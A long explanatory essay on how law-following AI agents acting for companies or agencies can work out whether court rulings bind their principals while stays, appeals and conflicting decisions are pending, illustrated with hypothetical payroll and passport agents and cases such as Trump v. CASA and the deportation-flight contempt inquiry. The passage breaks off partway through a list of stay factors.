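# How AI agents should act when court rulings are stayed, appealed or in conflict

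## Court rulings, appeals and law-following AI agents

A law-following AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person or organisation, its principal, but refuses to follow illegal orders or use illegal means, even when the principal wants it to. It needs to know what the law requires when it acts. Statutes and regulations determine most of this, but court rulings can change it. Many rulings are provisional because a higher court may suspend, narrow or reverse them, and a court elsewhere may decide the same point differently. United States federal law has long-standing doctrine on how people and companies should act while such questions are unresolved, but the question is new for AI agents and little has been written about it.

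In a hypothetical case, an AI agent runs the payroll for two warehouse companies, one in Louisiana and one in Oregon, and pays wages every evening. Both companies have told it to pay the lowest wage the law allows. A new federal rule has raised the minimum for seasonal warehouse workers from $16 to $18 an hour, and the Louisiana company has sued the Labor Department over it. On Monday a trial court in Louisiana finds the rule unlawful and orders the department not to enforce it against the company. On Thursday an appeals court suspends that order while it considers the department's appeal.

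On Monday evening the agent has to choose between paying $18 and $16 an hour in Louisiana. It then faces the same choice in Oregon, where the same rule applies but the employer took no part in the lawsuit. On Thursday it has to decide whether to return to $18. If it paid $16 from Monday to Wednesday, it also has to decide what to do about the missing $2 an hour. An instruction to obey the law does not help much here, because the agent is willing to obey but cannot tell which wage is lawful.

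### The path of a federal case

The federal courts have three levels, with the Supreme Court at the top. According to U.S. Courts' *Court Role and Structure*, 94 district courts establish the facts of a dispute and apply the law to them, and 13 courts of appeals check whether the court or agency below applied the law correctly.

Twelve of the courts of appeals each cover a region called a circuit. The thirteenth, the Federal Circuit, hears cases from the whole country on particular subjects, such as patents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Introduction To The Federal Court System*, the Fifth Circuit covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A party can appeal a district court's decision only to the circuit in which that court sits, according to a guide from the Fifth Circuit Library. The payroll dispute therefore goes to the Fifth Circuit in New Orleans. Oregon is in the Ninth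 Circuit, whose judges have no part in the Louisiana appeal.

Three judges normally hear an appeal. They work from written briefs and the trial record, and usually cannot take new evidence. The losing side usually has to wait for the district court's final decision before it appeals, but it can appeal some orders earlier, including those that block a policy while the case continues. Once a panel has published an opinion on a point, later panels of the same court cannot overrule it. The full court can overrule it in a rare procedure called en banc review, and so can the Supreme Court.

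The Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its cases. It receives 7,000 to 8,000 petitions a term and hears argument in about 80, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). When it declines a case, the lower court's ruling stands. A court of appeals therefore makes the final ruling in most disputes, and several courts of appeals may each issue a final ruling on a question that arises across the country. Parties can also ask the Supreme Court for emergency relief long before the lower courts have finished with a case. The Congressional Research Service lists requests to stay injunctions among the main kinds of emergency application.

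### Basic terms

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. A preliminary injunction lasts only while the court decides the case. The Federal Judicial Center says its purpose is to preserve the status quo, and that the judge may ask the party requesting it to post a bond. A permanent injunction usually comes with the final judgment, after a trial.

An appeal is a request that a higher court review a ruling. A stay suspends the effect of a ruling, usually until the appeal is over. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court explained that an injunction directs a person, whereas a stay acts on the judicial proceeding, sometimes by "temporarily divesting an order of enforceability". Thursday's stay in the payroll case therefore does not order the Louisiana company to do anything. It removes the protection the company gained on Monday, so the $18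 rule applies to it again.

Vacatur goes further than a stay because it cancels a ruling or regulation outright. In November 2024, a federal court in Texas vacated nationwide a Labor Department rule that set a higher salary threshold for exempting white-collar workers from overtime. Under the rule, employers would have had to pay these workers at least $1,128 a week to treat them as exempt. The threshold is now the earlier $684, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Rescinds 2024 DOL White Collar Overtime Expansion* (2026).

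A precedent is an earlier decision on similar facts and law. According to *Precedent*, a glossary entry from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, it ordinarily governs a later case unless a party can show that the earlier court was wrong or that the two cases differ significantly. A precedent is binding when the later court must follow its legal reasoning.

### Order, precedent and evidence

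A ruling can matter to an agent because it is an order to the agent's principal. A party named in an order risks punishment for contempt of court if it disobeys. An order directed at someone else may also protect the principal, as Monday's injunction protects the Louisiana company by restraining the Labor Department.

A ruling can also matter as precedent, because a judge in a later case may have to apply its reasoning to a different employer.

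Any ruling is evidence of how the dispute will end, even if it binds nobody outside the lawsuit. A careful opinion from a respected trial judge can help the agent predict what the appeals court will do. A stay can too, though it is often weaker evidence than it seems.

In *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), a dispute over officials whom the President had removed, the U.S. Supreme Court granted a stay and wrote that its interim orders are "not conclusive as to the merits". In the same sentence it told lower courts to let those orders inform their discretion in similar cases. The stay was therefore an order to the parties, guidance for other judges, and only tentative evidence of the final result, and recent Supreme Court orders show how hard it can be to keep these roles apart. A month later, in a case about research grants from the National Institutes of Health, Justice Gorsuch took the stronger view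 that the reasoning of an earlier interim decision "binds lower courts", even if such decisions need not settle the merits, according to SCOTUSblog. In *Emergency Orders as Precedents*, the law professor Stephen Vladeck was not persuaded by the Court's explanation in *Boyle* for giving an unsigned order such weight. Experts thus still disagree about how far an emergency order counts as precedent.

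A Supreme Court stay is weak evidence that the action it allows is legal, as the Court itself has pointed out. In September 2025 it stayed an injunction about foreign-aid funding, and wrote in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* that its order should not be read as a final determination and that the relief reflected a "preliminary view". In August 2026 the Court paused a ruling that had blocked parts of a presidential order on mail-in voting in 23 states and Washington, D.C. The Court did not address whether the presidential order was legal, according to WNYC's *Supreme Court gives Trump an interim win on his mail voting order*, so an AI agent would have been wrong to treat the pause as proof that it was.

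Some added facts would make order, precedent and evidence conflict in the payroll case. Suppose that some years ago the Fifth Circuit published an opinion that reads the wage statute too narrowly for the $18 rule to stand. Suppose also that the Supreme Court has since cast doubt on that reading, and that most specialists expect it to uphold the rule eventually. The appeals court granted Thursday's stay for a separate reason, which is that it doubts the company sued in the right court. Each consideration then supports the following wage.

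| | Orders in force | Binding precedent | Likely final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, Monday evening | $16 | $16 | $18 |
| Louisiana, Thursday evening | $18 | $16 | $18 |
| Oregon, both evenings | $18 (no order lifts the rule) | None from the Fifth Circuit | $18 |

The stay changes one cell of the table. It does not overrule the old Fifth Circuit opinion, and it barely changes the forecast, because the judges granted it for a reason unrelated to wages. An agent that reduced everything the courts have said to a single measure would misjudge the legal situation on at least one of the two evenings in Louisiana.

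Evidence about how a dispute will end also has to cover more than judges' views. Two Texas rulings went against the Labor Department's overtime rule. The department appealed the first under President Biden and the second, in February 2025, under President Trump. It later moved to withdraw both appeals, saying it planned to revisit the rule, and in May 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed the last one without ruling on the merits, according to the National Law Review. The department rescinded the rule the same month. Someone who had correctly predicted the judges' view of the statute could still have been wrong about how the dispute would end, because the department gave up the rule before the appeals court ruled on it.

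### The law-following AI proposal

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, Fordham Law Review, 2025) makes the fullest case for agents that obey the law. It argues that a future agent able to do anything a human expert can do at a computer should be loyal to its principal, but only within the law. The agent should refuse illegal orders and also illegal means to a lawful end. For example, an agent told to collect a debt would not break into the debtor's email to do it. The article contrasts this with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever it expects the benefit to its principal to outweigh the legal penalties.

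Older proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues reject that assumption because current models can already read and reason about legal texts in ordinary language. They expect future agents to find the applicable law, track changes in it and consult lawyers in hard cases. They also propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, without giving the agents any rights. But they care much more about core criminal, constitutional and tort law than about niche rules, and they accept that an agent should perhaps sometimes take an action it thinks may be illegal.

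They think the argument is strongest for government. Human officials who break the law risk prosecution, lawsuits and disgrace, which an AI agent does not fear. In their example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine as punishment for disrespect, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the claim fails because the statute applies only to a "person". The state has immunity and the medical staff were deceived, so the prisoner has nobody to sue. Designing the agent to follow the law would prevent the harm, which a lawsuit cannot repair.

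More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records lively disagreement about whether liability can discipline private companies that use AI agents. But few participants disputed that liability will deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials.

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) is much more tentative about agents with private principals. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan have no strong opinion on how the law should regulate such agents, though they would prefer them to be law-following. The payroll agent is therefore a marginal case for them, both because it works for companies and because a wage regulation is some distance from core criminal law. But provisional rulings cause at least as much trouble for government AI agents. In the disputes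 over foreign aid and mail-in voting, one court blocked official policies and another revived them, and an agency's own AI agents would have had to carry out those policies or stop.

The authors prefer law to ethics as a constraint on AI agents partly because legal questions are easier to settle. They write that law has "established processes for authoritatively resolving disputes" about what legal rules mean and where they apply, and that ethics has none. The workshop report also calls law "more easily resolvable" than morality.

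Stays, appeals and splits between courts test this claim, because the process may be unfinished when the agent has to act. *Supreme Court Emergency Orders and Trump 2.0* describes this difficulty for a challenged presidential order. The courts provide certainty only when the Supreme Court decides the case or declines to hear it, which can take years. If the order stays in effect during that time and turns out to be illegal, people have lived under illegal action. If courts block it and it turns out to be lawful, they have held up an elected president for much of a term. A split can last even longer, because two courts of appeals may reach final decisions that conflict, and the Supreme Court does not have to resolve the disagreement.

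A defender of the proposal can fairly answer that the law's procedures also cover the period while an appeal is pending. A stay is an authoritative decision about which rule applies until the appeal ends, and moral argument has no equivalent. I think this is the best reply available, and it mostly works for the Louisiana company, because the law still sets a wage for Thursday evening, which is $18.

 

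The reply gives less information about what the principal may owe later, as a real dispute over farm wages shows. The H-2A programme lets US employers hire foreign workers for seasonal farm jobs, at wages no lower than a federal minimum. In October 2025 the Labor Department changed the formula for that minimum, lowering it in California from $19.97 to $16.90 an hour, according to Wallace (2026), in *Trump's farmworker pay cut moved $2.5 billion a year from workers*. On 26 August 2026 a federal judge in California found the new formula unlawful but did not vacate it, and told the department to write another.

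The U.S. Department of Labor's *OFLC Announces Updates to Implementation of the H-2A Adverse Effect Wage Rate* (2026), a notice the judge ordered, states that the current rates remain in effect. The department warns employers that, once new rates exist, they may have to make up the difference for work done from 2 September onwards. It says that no such debt exists yet and disputes that a court can impose one. It also reminds employers to keep the names and addresses of workers who might later be entitled to back pay.

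Wallace reports that the department has until 30 December to replace the formula, and that the minimum will otherwise return to the rates set under the Biden administration. If California's old rate came back and back pay covered the whole difference, a grower paying the current minimum would owe another $3.07 per hour, or about $123 for a 40-hour week. A payroll agent working for that grower can lawfully pay the current rate and keep the records, but the final cost of the week's work is still uncertain.

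## Working out whom a ruling binds

On Monday evening the payroll agent needs to find out how the Louisiana ruling affects each of its two principals. It should read the order itself, which may be a short passage at the end of a long opinion, because the judge's reasoning is not binding. The order may require a principal to do something or to stop, protect the principal by restraining someone else, or leave the principal out. A court may also have cancelled a regulation, which usually affects everyone the regulation covered.

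### What each position means for the agent

If an order requires the principal to do something, the agent has to comply while the order is in force, even if the principal has appealed and expects to win. If a court orders the Oregon company to stop deducting the cost of uniforms from wages, the agent must leave the deduction out of that evening's payroll. It should also refuse to collect the same money as an "equipment fee", since a judge would probably see the fee as a way around the order.

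Monday's order protects the Louisiana company only from the Labor Department. The company can pay $16 or go on paying $18. But its workers were not parties to the lawsuit, and the order does not stop them from suing for the $2 difference if the wage statute lets them. The agent should tell the company who can still sue it. Whether the company would owe the money after a reversal is a separate question.

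The Oregon company is outside the order and has to keep paying $18. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), Justice Barrett illustrated this with a dispute between neighbours. If one neighbour wins an order against loud music, the whole street enjoys the quiet, but only the neighbour who sued can enforce the order. If the noise starts again, anyone else who wants it stopped has to file a new suit. A new plaintiff can sometimes hold a private defendant, but not the federal government, to a point it has already lost in court. The Oregon company would therefore have to argue from the beginning that the wage rule is unlawful.

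Location matters less here than who the parties to the case are. Monday's order covers neither the Oregon company nor any other warehouse company in Louisiana, and the trial judge's opinion is not binding precedent even for other judges in the same district. An injunction between two parties can also apply outside the issuing court's region. If the Louisiana company in the case opened a warehouse in Oregon, Monday's order could protect it there too, depending on the wording.

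If the Louisiana court had vacated the wage rule, the Oregon company could generally have stopped applying it too. Vacating a federal rule does not change state law, so the agent would then have gone back to $16 or Oregon's own minimum, whichever was higher.

### Who has to obey an injunction

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d)(2), an injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them. It binds them only if they have actual notice of it, through formal service or in some other way. The Supreme Court explained in *Regal Knitwear Co. v. NLRB* (1945) that injunctions cover helpers so that a defendant cannot defeat an order by getting someone else to do the forbidden act. It also said that a court cannot punish people who act independently and whose rights no court has considered.

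The rule is fairly clear for software that an enjoined company runs itself. The company is a party, so it has to stop the forbidden conduct whether a clerk or a program carries it out. If the Oregon company's agent goes on deducting the cost of uniforms, the company has disobeyed the court. Saying that nobody intended this would not help the company much, because the Supreme Court held in *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co.* (1949), a case about wages, that a company can be in civil contempt without having disobeyed on purpose.

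No court has decided whether an injunction can bind an AI agent directly, and the word "agents" in the rule does not settle the question. In law an agent is normally a person or organisation that acts for another, and a court cannot fine or jail a program. The question matters little as long as a company is responsible for the system. In practice, it matters more whether the order binds the firm that supplies the payroll software. If that firm runs the Oregon company's payroll and knows about the order, it probably has to obey as the company's agent or as a helper.

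Actual notice is harder to apply to software. Suppose the payroll agent reads the new order on the court's website at six in the evening, and no employee sees it until the next morning. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its human agents learn in the course of their work. No court has decided whether this rule extends to what a program reads. The company can avoid the problem by having the agent stop the forbidden deduction at once and send the order to a responsible person.

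It is harder to tell whether a ruling covers an independent user's agent. Suppose a court forbids an AI company to let its shopping agent log in to a retailer's website, an order Amazon has sought against Perplexity. A florist has built a purchasing agent on the company's model and uses it on the same website. The florist is not a party to the case and does not work for the AI company. If the company has no part in how the florist uses the model, the florist looks like an independent actor and the injunction probably does not apply. But if the company responds to the injunction by giving customers a kit for rebuilding the banned agent, and the florist uses the kit knowing about the order, the two are probably acting in concert.

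Many real cases would fall between these two. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company supplies the computation for every log-in and could cut the florist off. If the florist downloaded the model a year ago, the company may not know what the model is doing. This difference could well matter to a judge, but no court has decided whether supplying a model counts as participating in what a customer's agent does with it.

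Even if the injunction does not bind the florist, the log-ins may be illegal. If the court found that the company had broken a law on computer access, the retailer could sue the florist under the same law. The florist's agent should therefore treat the opinion as a warning about its own conduct.

### What *Trump v. CASA* decided

Rule 65(d)(2) is about who has to obey an injunction, while *CASA* is about whom an injunction can protect. A universal injunction against a government policy binds only the government and those acting for it, but it protects everyone the policy would affect. The two questions are easy to confuse because people often say that such an injunction "binds the whole country".

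The case arose from an executive order that President Trump issued in January 2025. The order told federal agencies to stop recognising some children born in the United States as citizens. It applied if the father was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident and the mother was in the country unlawfully or only temporarily. District courts in Maryland, Washington state and Massachusetts found the order likely unlawful and barred officials from applying it to anyone. The government asked the Supreme Court only to limit these injunctions to the people, organisations and states that had sued, so the Court did not consider whether the order was constitutional.

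On 27 June 2025 six justices held that universal injunctions "likely exceed" the power Congress has given the federal courts. That power comes from the Judiciary Act of 1789, which let the courts hear suits "in equity", the branch of English law that offered remedies such as injunctions. The Supreme Court reads the Act as allowing only remedies similar to those that courts of equity granted when the country was founded. English judges at that time generally gave relief only to the parties to a suit. Some scholars date the first American universal injunction to 1963, while others point to earlier examples, all from the twentieth century. The majority concluded that no similar remedy existed at the founding, and that arguments about the usefulness of universal injunctions were irrelevant.

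The challengers' main historical example was the bill of peace, which let an English court settle a whole group's claims in one suit. The majority answered that these groups were small and cohesive, and that the result bound every member, win or lose. It saw the bill's modern descendant as the class action, in which a few people sue for a larger group that a judge has approved. With a universal injunction, by contrast, people who did not sue benefit from a win but are not bound by a loss. The government complained that its opponents therefore needed to win only once, while it had to win everywhere.

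Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that constitutional guarantees would become "meaningful in name only" for people who had not sued. The majority understood Justice Jackson's separate dissent to mean that the executive must follow the reasoning of any court order everywhere. It rejected that view, replying that if a judge in Alaska holds a criminal statute unconstitutional, the government can still prosecute someone under that statute in Maryland. An agent therefore has to check whom each order protects. Under the view the majority rejected, a single ruling against a federal policy would settle the matter for every principal until a higher court disagreed.

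The Court stayed the three injunctions only to the extent that they were broader than necessary to give each plaintiff "complete relief", and told the lower courts to work out what that meant. Agencies could start preparing public guidance immediately, but the part of the executive order that denied recognition of citizenship could not take effect for 30 days, until 27 July.

### The routes that remain open

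An injunction can still help people who did not sue if the court has no other workable way to give the plaintiff complete relief. The order against loud music is the simplest example. The states argued that theirs was such a case, because children move across state lines and the states would have to check the immigration status of parents for benefit programmes. The government suggested that a court could instead block the policy only within the suing states, including for children born elsewhere who live there, or require the government to treat the affected children as eligible for federally funded benefits. The justices left this dispute to the lower courts. Justice Alito noted that it is also unsettled whether an injunction won by a state on behalf of its residents protects all of them.

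Class actions also remain available, and courts may still be able to vacate agency rules. The majority said in a footnote that it was not deciding whether the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how agencies make rules and how courts review them, allows courts to vacate agency action. Courts cannot use the Act to vacate an executive order itself, because the Act does not cover the President's own actions.

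The law professor Mila Sohoni (2026), in *In CASA You Missed It*, argues that the decision closed one route to broad relief and left these others intact. Sohoni distinguishes remedies that a court cannot divide from those it could divide only in an unworkable way. A census form, for example, either asks about citizenship or does not. Sohoni also uses the Court's method to support vacatur. The majority relied on nineteenth-century cases to explain what the 1789 Act allows, so practice after 1946 should help explain what the Administrative Procedure Act allows. Courts were vacating rules for everyone within a few decades of that Act.

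The Trump administration has read the decision much more broadly. On the day of the ruling, Attorney General Pam Bondi said that a birthright citizenship case in Oregon would "only affect the plaintiff in Oregon". When a judge later protected a nationwide class, a White House spokesman called that ruling an unlawful attempt to get around the Supreme Court. Sohoni had filed a brief in *CASA* against the government's position, so the essay is not neutral. But the decision's text supports its main point, since the majority expressly left vacatur undecided and sent the states' claim to universal relief back to the lower courts.

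Sohoni's reading is less secure when a judge protects a class before certifying (formally approving) it. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025), decided a few weeks before *CASA*, the Supreme Court said that courts may give temporary relief to a proposed class. Sohoni argues that this still holds, but a post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, argues that such relief conflicts with *CASA* because judges should certify a class before protecting it. In 2026 the Eighth Circuit stayed an order protecting protesters in Minnesota partly for a similar reason, calling relief for a broad uncertified class "a universal injunction by another name".

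An AI agent working for a federal agency does not need to settle this debate before it acts. If a court has protected a provisional class and no higher court has stayed the order, the agency has to obey the order, even while it argues for the administration's broader reading on appeal.

### What happened to the injunctions

The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counts 34 cases in which courts had issued nationwide injunctions against the second Trump administration by the day of the *CASA* decision. A year later, 14 of these injunctions were still in effect.

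| Status on 27 June 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nationwide injunction in effect | 14 |
| Injunction for a nationwide class in effect | 2 |
| Injunction for a class stayed by the Supreme Court | 1 |
| Injunction narrowed to the named plaintiffs | 2 |
| Nationwide injunction stayed | 2 |
| Injunction vacated | 5 |
| Agency action itself vacated | 2 |
| Policy struck down by the Supreme Court | 1 |
| Case voluntarily dismissed | 5 |

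*CASA* directly caused fewer of these changes than one might expect. Only one of the five decisions to vacate an injunction relied on it, and only in part. Courts were still blocking the challenged policy for everyone in 19 of the 34 cases: 14 through surviving injunctions, two through class injunctions, two by vacating the agency action, and one because the Supreme Court struck down the policy.

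In four of the five dismissed cases, the government had agreed to give up the policy. An agent that searched only for injunctions would find none and might wrongly conclude that the policy applied again.

Courts issued nationwide injunctions in 34 cases in the roughly five months between the inauguration and *CASA*, and in 16 more during the year after the decision. President Trump also issued fewer executive orders after the decision, 104 in that year compared with 164 before it. The Congressional Research Service thinks some plaintiffs probably switched to class actions or to suits under the Administrative Procedure Act. Its count leaves out injunctions for classes that a judge had already certified, even provisionally, and rules that a court vacated without also issuing an injunction, so it doesn't show how often courts blocked a policy for everyone.

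Judges' labels for their orders are not reliable either. In one of the 16 cases, about a presidential order on elections, the judge wrote that the court was "not issuing universal relief". The Congressional Research Service counted the case anyway, because the injunction blocked parts of the presidential order entirely. An agent that searched the opinion for the word "universal" would have misjudged the injunction's scope.

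### Birthright citizenship, date by date

The litigation over the citizenship order shows how a person's legal position can change while the policy stays the same. Suppose an AI agent handles passport applications for the State Department. The courts have restrained the government, which includes the agent's principal, so the agent has to ask whom each injunction protects. It should first check whether the executive order would cover the child. If the father is a lawful permanent resident, for example, the order does not apply and the agent can process the application as usual.

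Three other children do fall within the order. One is the child of a woman who sued in Maryland. Another lives in New Jersey, one of the suing states, and the third lives in Texas, which did not sue. None of their families has joined any other lawsuit.

Until the *CASA* decision on 27 June 2025, the universal injunctions protected all these children, so the agent did not need to tell them apart. After the decision, the Maryland injunction still protected the plaintiff's child. The child in New Jersey had some protection through the state, but the lower courts had not yet decided how much. The child in Texas belonged to none of the protected groups, so the only certain protection was the 30-day delay.

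Meanwhile, three families filed a new case in New Hampshire for themselves and others in the same situation. According to Ballotpedia's *Trump v. Barbara*, the parents included a Honduran asylum applicant, referred to as Barbara, and a Taiwanese student whose daughter was born in April 2025. On 10 July Judge Joseph Laplante provisionally certified a class of all the children the order affected and blocked the government from applying the order to them. The child in Texas became a class member that day without the family doing anything.

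Later in July, before the delay ended, two courts found that the states needed universal injunctions. An appeals court upheld the one in the Washington case because the suing states would not otherwise get complete relief. Two days later, Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts refused to narrow another for the same reason, according to Just Security. The First Circuit later affirmed the relevant part of that injunction. The Maryland case also became a class action.

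An agent that recorded each child's position would have produced the following table.

| Date | Maryland plaintiff's child | Child in New Jersey | Child in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | Named plaintiff | Resident of a suing state | None, but universal injunctions apply |
| 27 June 2025, *CASA* | Named plaintiff | Resident of a suing state, extent of protection undecided | None, certain only of the 30-day delay |
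| 10 July 2025, class order | Named plaintiff and class member | Resident of a suing state and class member | Class member |
| 27 July 2025, delay over | Named plaintiff and class member | Resident of a suing state and class member | Class member, also covered by the states' injunctions |
| 30 June 2026, *Barbara* | No sorting needed | No sorting needed | No sorting needed |

The agent should have processed all three applications normally on each of these dates. It still needed to record the reasons for each approval, because one reason could have stopped applying while another still held. Suppose a higher court had stayed the class order and the courts had accepted the government's proposal to limit the states' injunctions to the suing states. From 27 July, the State Department could then have refused a passport to the child in Texas but would still have had to issue one to the child in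 New Jersey. If the family in Texas had moved to New Jersey, their child would have gained protection under that proposal. An agent that had stored only "approve" for each child would not have known which files to reopen.

It is harder to tell which applicants are protected as members of the organisations that sued. The government argued that the courts could not protect members whom the complaints did not identify, and the Supreme Court left that question open in *CASA*. The organisations objected to disclosing their members to the government. An AI agent handling passport applications might therefore have no record that an injunction protects a particular applicant. It would need to let applicants state that they are members, and a human official would have to decide what proof to accept.

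On 26 September 2025, the government asked the Supreme Court to take the New Hampshire case before the appeals court had ruled, according to the Court's docket for *Trump v. Barbara* (2025). The Court agreed on 5 December. On 30 June 2026 it ruled against the executive order by six votes to three, according to Semafor's *Supreme Court rejects Trump's birthright citizenship executive order* (2026).

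Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that children born in the United States to parents who are there unlawfully or temporarily "are citizens at birth" under the Fourteenth Amendment, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court strikes down Trump's birthright citizenship executive order in landmark decision*. Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the result but relied only on a citizenship statute, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association. Congress could change that statute, but it could not override the majority's reading of the Constitution with an ordinary law.

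The formal judgment in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) only affirms the New Hampshire district court's judgment and does not mention children outside that case. The decision reaches everyone because the majority's reasoning is binding precedent for every court in the country. The government's lawyer had also told the justices during the argument in *CASA* that the government would respect the Court's opinions as well as its judgments. An AI agent processing passports that read only the judgment would have kept sorting children by class membership and state when there was no longer a reason to do so.

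## Checking whether a ruling is in force during an appeal

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 62(c), an injunction from a federal court remains in force during an appeal unless a court orders otherwise. But the winner of a money judgment normally cannot collect for the first 30 days, and the loser can extend that delay by posting a bond.

If the Labor Department appeals on Monday night, the Louisiana company can therefore still pay $16 on Tuesday and Wednesday. An agent that reads in the news that a case is on appeal learns that the result may change, but has no reason to act differently that evening.

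### Contempt of an order that was wrong

In April 1963 a state judge in Birmingham, Alabama, ordered civil rights leaders, among them Martin Luther King Jr., not to march without a city permit. They marched on Good Friday and Easter Sunday without asking a court to lift the order. The judge sentenced eight ministers to five days in jail and a $50 fine each. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) the Supreme Court upheld the sentences by five votes to four. The majority accepted that the permit ordinance raised serious constitutional questions, but held that the ministers should have taken them to court before disobeying the judge's order.

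Two years later, in *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham*, the Court reversed the conviction of one of the same ministers under the ordinance for the Good Friday march, because the ordinance as written was unconstitutional. A person prosecuted for breaking a statute can defend the case by showing that the statute is invalid, but under the collateral bar rule, a person charged with criminal contempt for disobeying a court order usually cannot defend the charge by showing that the order was wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a law-following AI agent should perhaps sometimes take an action it thinks may be illegal, but there is far less room for that when a judge has given the agent's principal a direct order.

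*Walker* built on *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947). In 1946 the federal government was running coal mines it had seized during a labour conflict, and the United Mine Workers gave notice that it was ending its contract. A district judge ordered the union to withdraw the notice while the court considered the case. The union believed that a 1932 statute left the court no power to issue such an order, and the miners walked out. The judge fined the union $3.5 million and its president, John L. Lewis, $10,000. The Supreme Court held that the statute did not apply. It added that the judge could have punished the union even if the statute had applied, because a court may keep things as they are while it decides whether it has jurisdiction. But the Court found the union's fine excessive, cut it to $700,000 and made the other $2.8 million payable only if the union still refused to comply.

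Under the same decision, a criminal contempt finding survives if a higher court reverses the order, but a civil one does not. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. Civil contempt either pressures someone to obey, for example with a daily fine, or compensates the other side. Suppose the Oregon company keeps deducting the cost of uniforms, and the judge orders it to pay $10,000 in compensation to its workers and a $50,000 criminal fine. If the appeals court later reverses the order because the judge misread the wage statute, the company still owes the $50,000 but not the $10,000.

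The exceptions are narrow. Under *Walker*, people may have a defence if the order was "transparently invalid", or if they asked the courts to lift it and met only delay. The bar also does not apply if the court plainly had no power over the matter. Courts treat orders to disclose information differently because a disclosure cannot be undone. In *Maness v. Meyers* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a lawyer could not be punished for advising a client in good faith to withhold material that might incriminate the client.

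An AI agent should not rely on these exceptions on its own judgement. Four Supreme Court justices thought the Birmingham ministers should win, and the ministers still went to jail. The exception for delay also requires going to court first, which is the job of the principal's lawyers. An agent that thinks an order is plainly void should tell the lawyers at once and obey it in the meantime.

### The contempt inquiry over the deportation flights

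The collateral bar rule is central to *J.G.G. v. Trump*. In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 statute, to remove alleged members of a Venezuelan gang. Detainees sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, and Judge James Boasberg held an emergency hearing on Saturday 15 March. According to his later 2025 opinion in the case, two planes left Texas during a break in the hearing, at about 5:25 and 5:45 p.m. At about 6:45 he told the government's lawyer that anyone covered by the order who was in the air had to be returned to the United States. His written order, issued at 7:25, barred the government from "removing" them. The planes landed in Honduras at 7:37 and 8:10, waited there for several hours and flew on to El Salvador. Most of the passengers were in a Salvadoran prison by the next morning.

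On 7 April the Supreme Court vacated the order because the detainees had used the wrong kind of lawsuit in the wrong court. Nine days later Boasberg nevertheless found probable cause for criminal contempt. He relied on *Walker*, reasoning that the government had to obey the order until a court reversed it and that the later reversal did not excuse earlier disobedience.

In August 2025 a panel of the appeals court threw out the finding by two votes to one, and the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Judge Katsas thought the order too unclear to support a conviction. Judge Rao objected that Boasberg had used the threat of prosecution to enforce an order that no longer existed, by offering to drop the matter if the government took custody of the men again. The D.C. Circuit's *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025) records that the full court declined to rehear the case, and Boasberg then resumed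 the inquiry and scheduled witnesses. The panel paused the hearings on 12 December with an administrative stay.

In April 2026, a divided D.C. Circuit panel ordered Boasberg to end the inquiry (*In re Trump*, 2026), reasoning that the written order did not mention handing the men over to another country and that the government had already named the official responsible, then-Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem. On 22 June the full court vacated that ruling and agreed to hear the case itself. Its order also stated that the administrative stay of 12 December was in effect. The court heard argument on 29 September. Many of its questions were sceptical of the government's position, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026), but the judges did not indicate when they would rule.

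These rulings against Boasberg were based on how clear the order was and on the limits of a judge's power to investigate. They do not establish that officials may ignore an order they expect to have overturned on appeal. A defendant in a criminal contempt case can argue that the order was unclear, which is a different defence from arguing that it was wrong.

An AI agent managing the transfer would have had two slightly different instructions. The spoken one covered people already in the air, while the written one used a word that could mean either leaving the country or being handed over on arrival. More than four hours passed between the written order and the landing in El Salvador, which was enough time to keep the passengers on the planes and ask the judge to clarify. An agent that instead picks the reading that lets it finish its task creates the kind of evidence judges use to decide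 whether disobedience was wilful. An agent must also be able to stop partway through a task, since court orders often arrive after one has begun.

### How a party gets a stay

A party that wants to suspend an order normally has to first ask the judge who issued it. If the judge refuses, or asking is impracticable, the party can go to the court of appeals under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 8. After that, it can apply to the Supreme Court, where the justice responsible for the circuit can act alone or refer the request to all nine justices.

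A dispute over the government's files on the financier Jeffrey Epstein went through the first two steps in autumn 2026. Judge Emmet Sullivan had ordered the Justice Department to start reviewing foreign-language documents, and in September he set a new deadline of 24 September. According to IBTimes UK's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects Trump DOJ's Bid to Halt Epstein Files Review* (2026), the department asked Sullivan for a partial stay on 18 September. He refused on 21 September but paused the deadline so that the department could apply to the appeals court. It applied the next day, and the appeals court refused on 28 October. An agent assigned to the review would have had to notice that Sullivan had briefly paused the deadline despite refusing the stay, and that the pause was only to allow the application to the appeals court.

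Courts decide these requests by weighing four factors, which the Supreme Court restated in *Nken v. Holder*:

1. whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to win the appeal;
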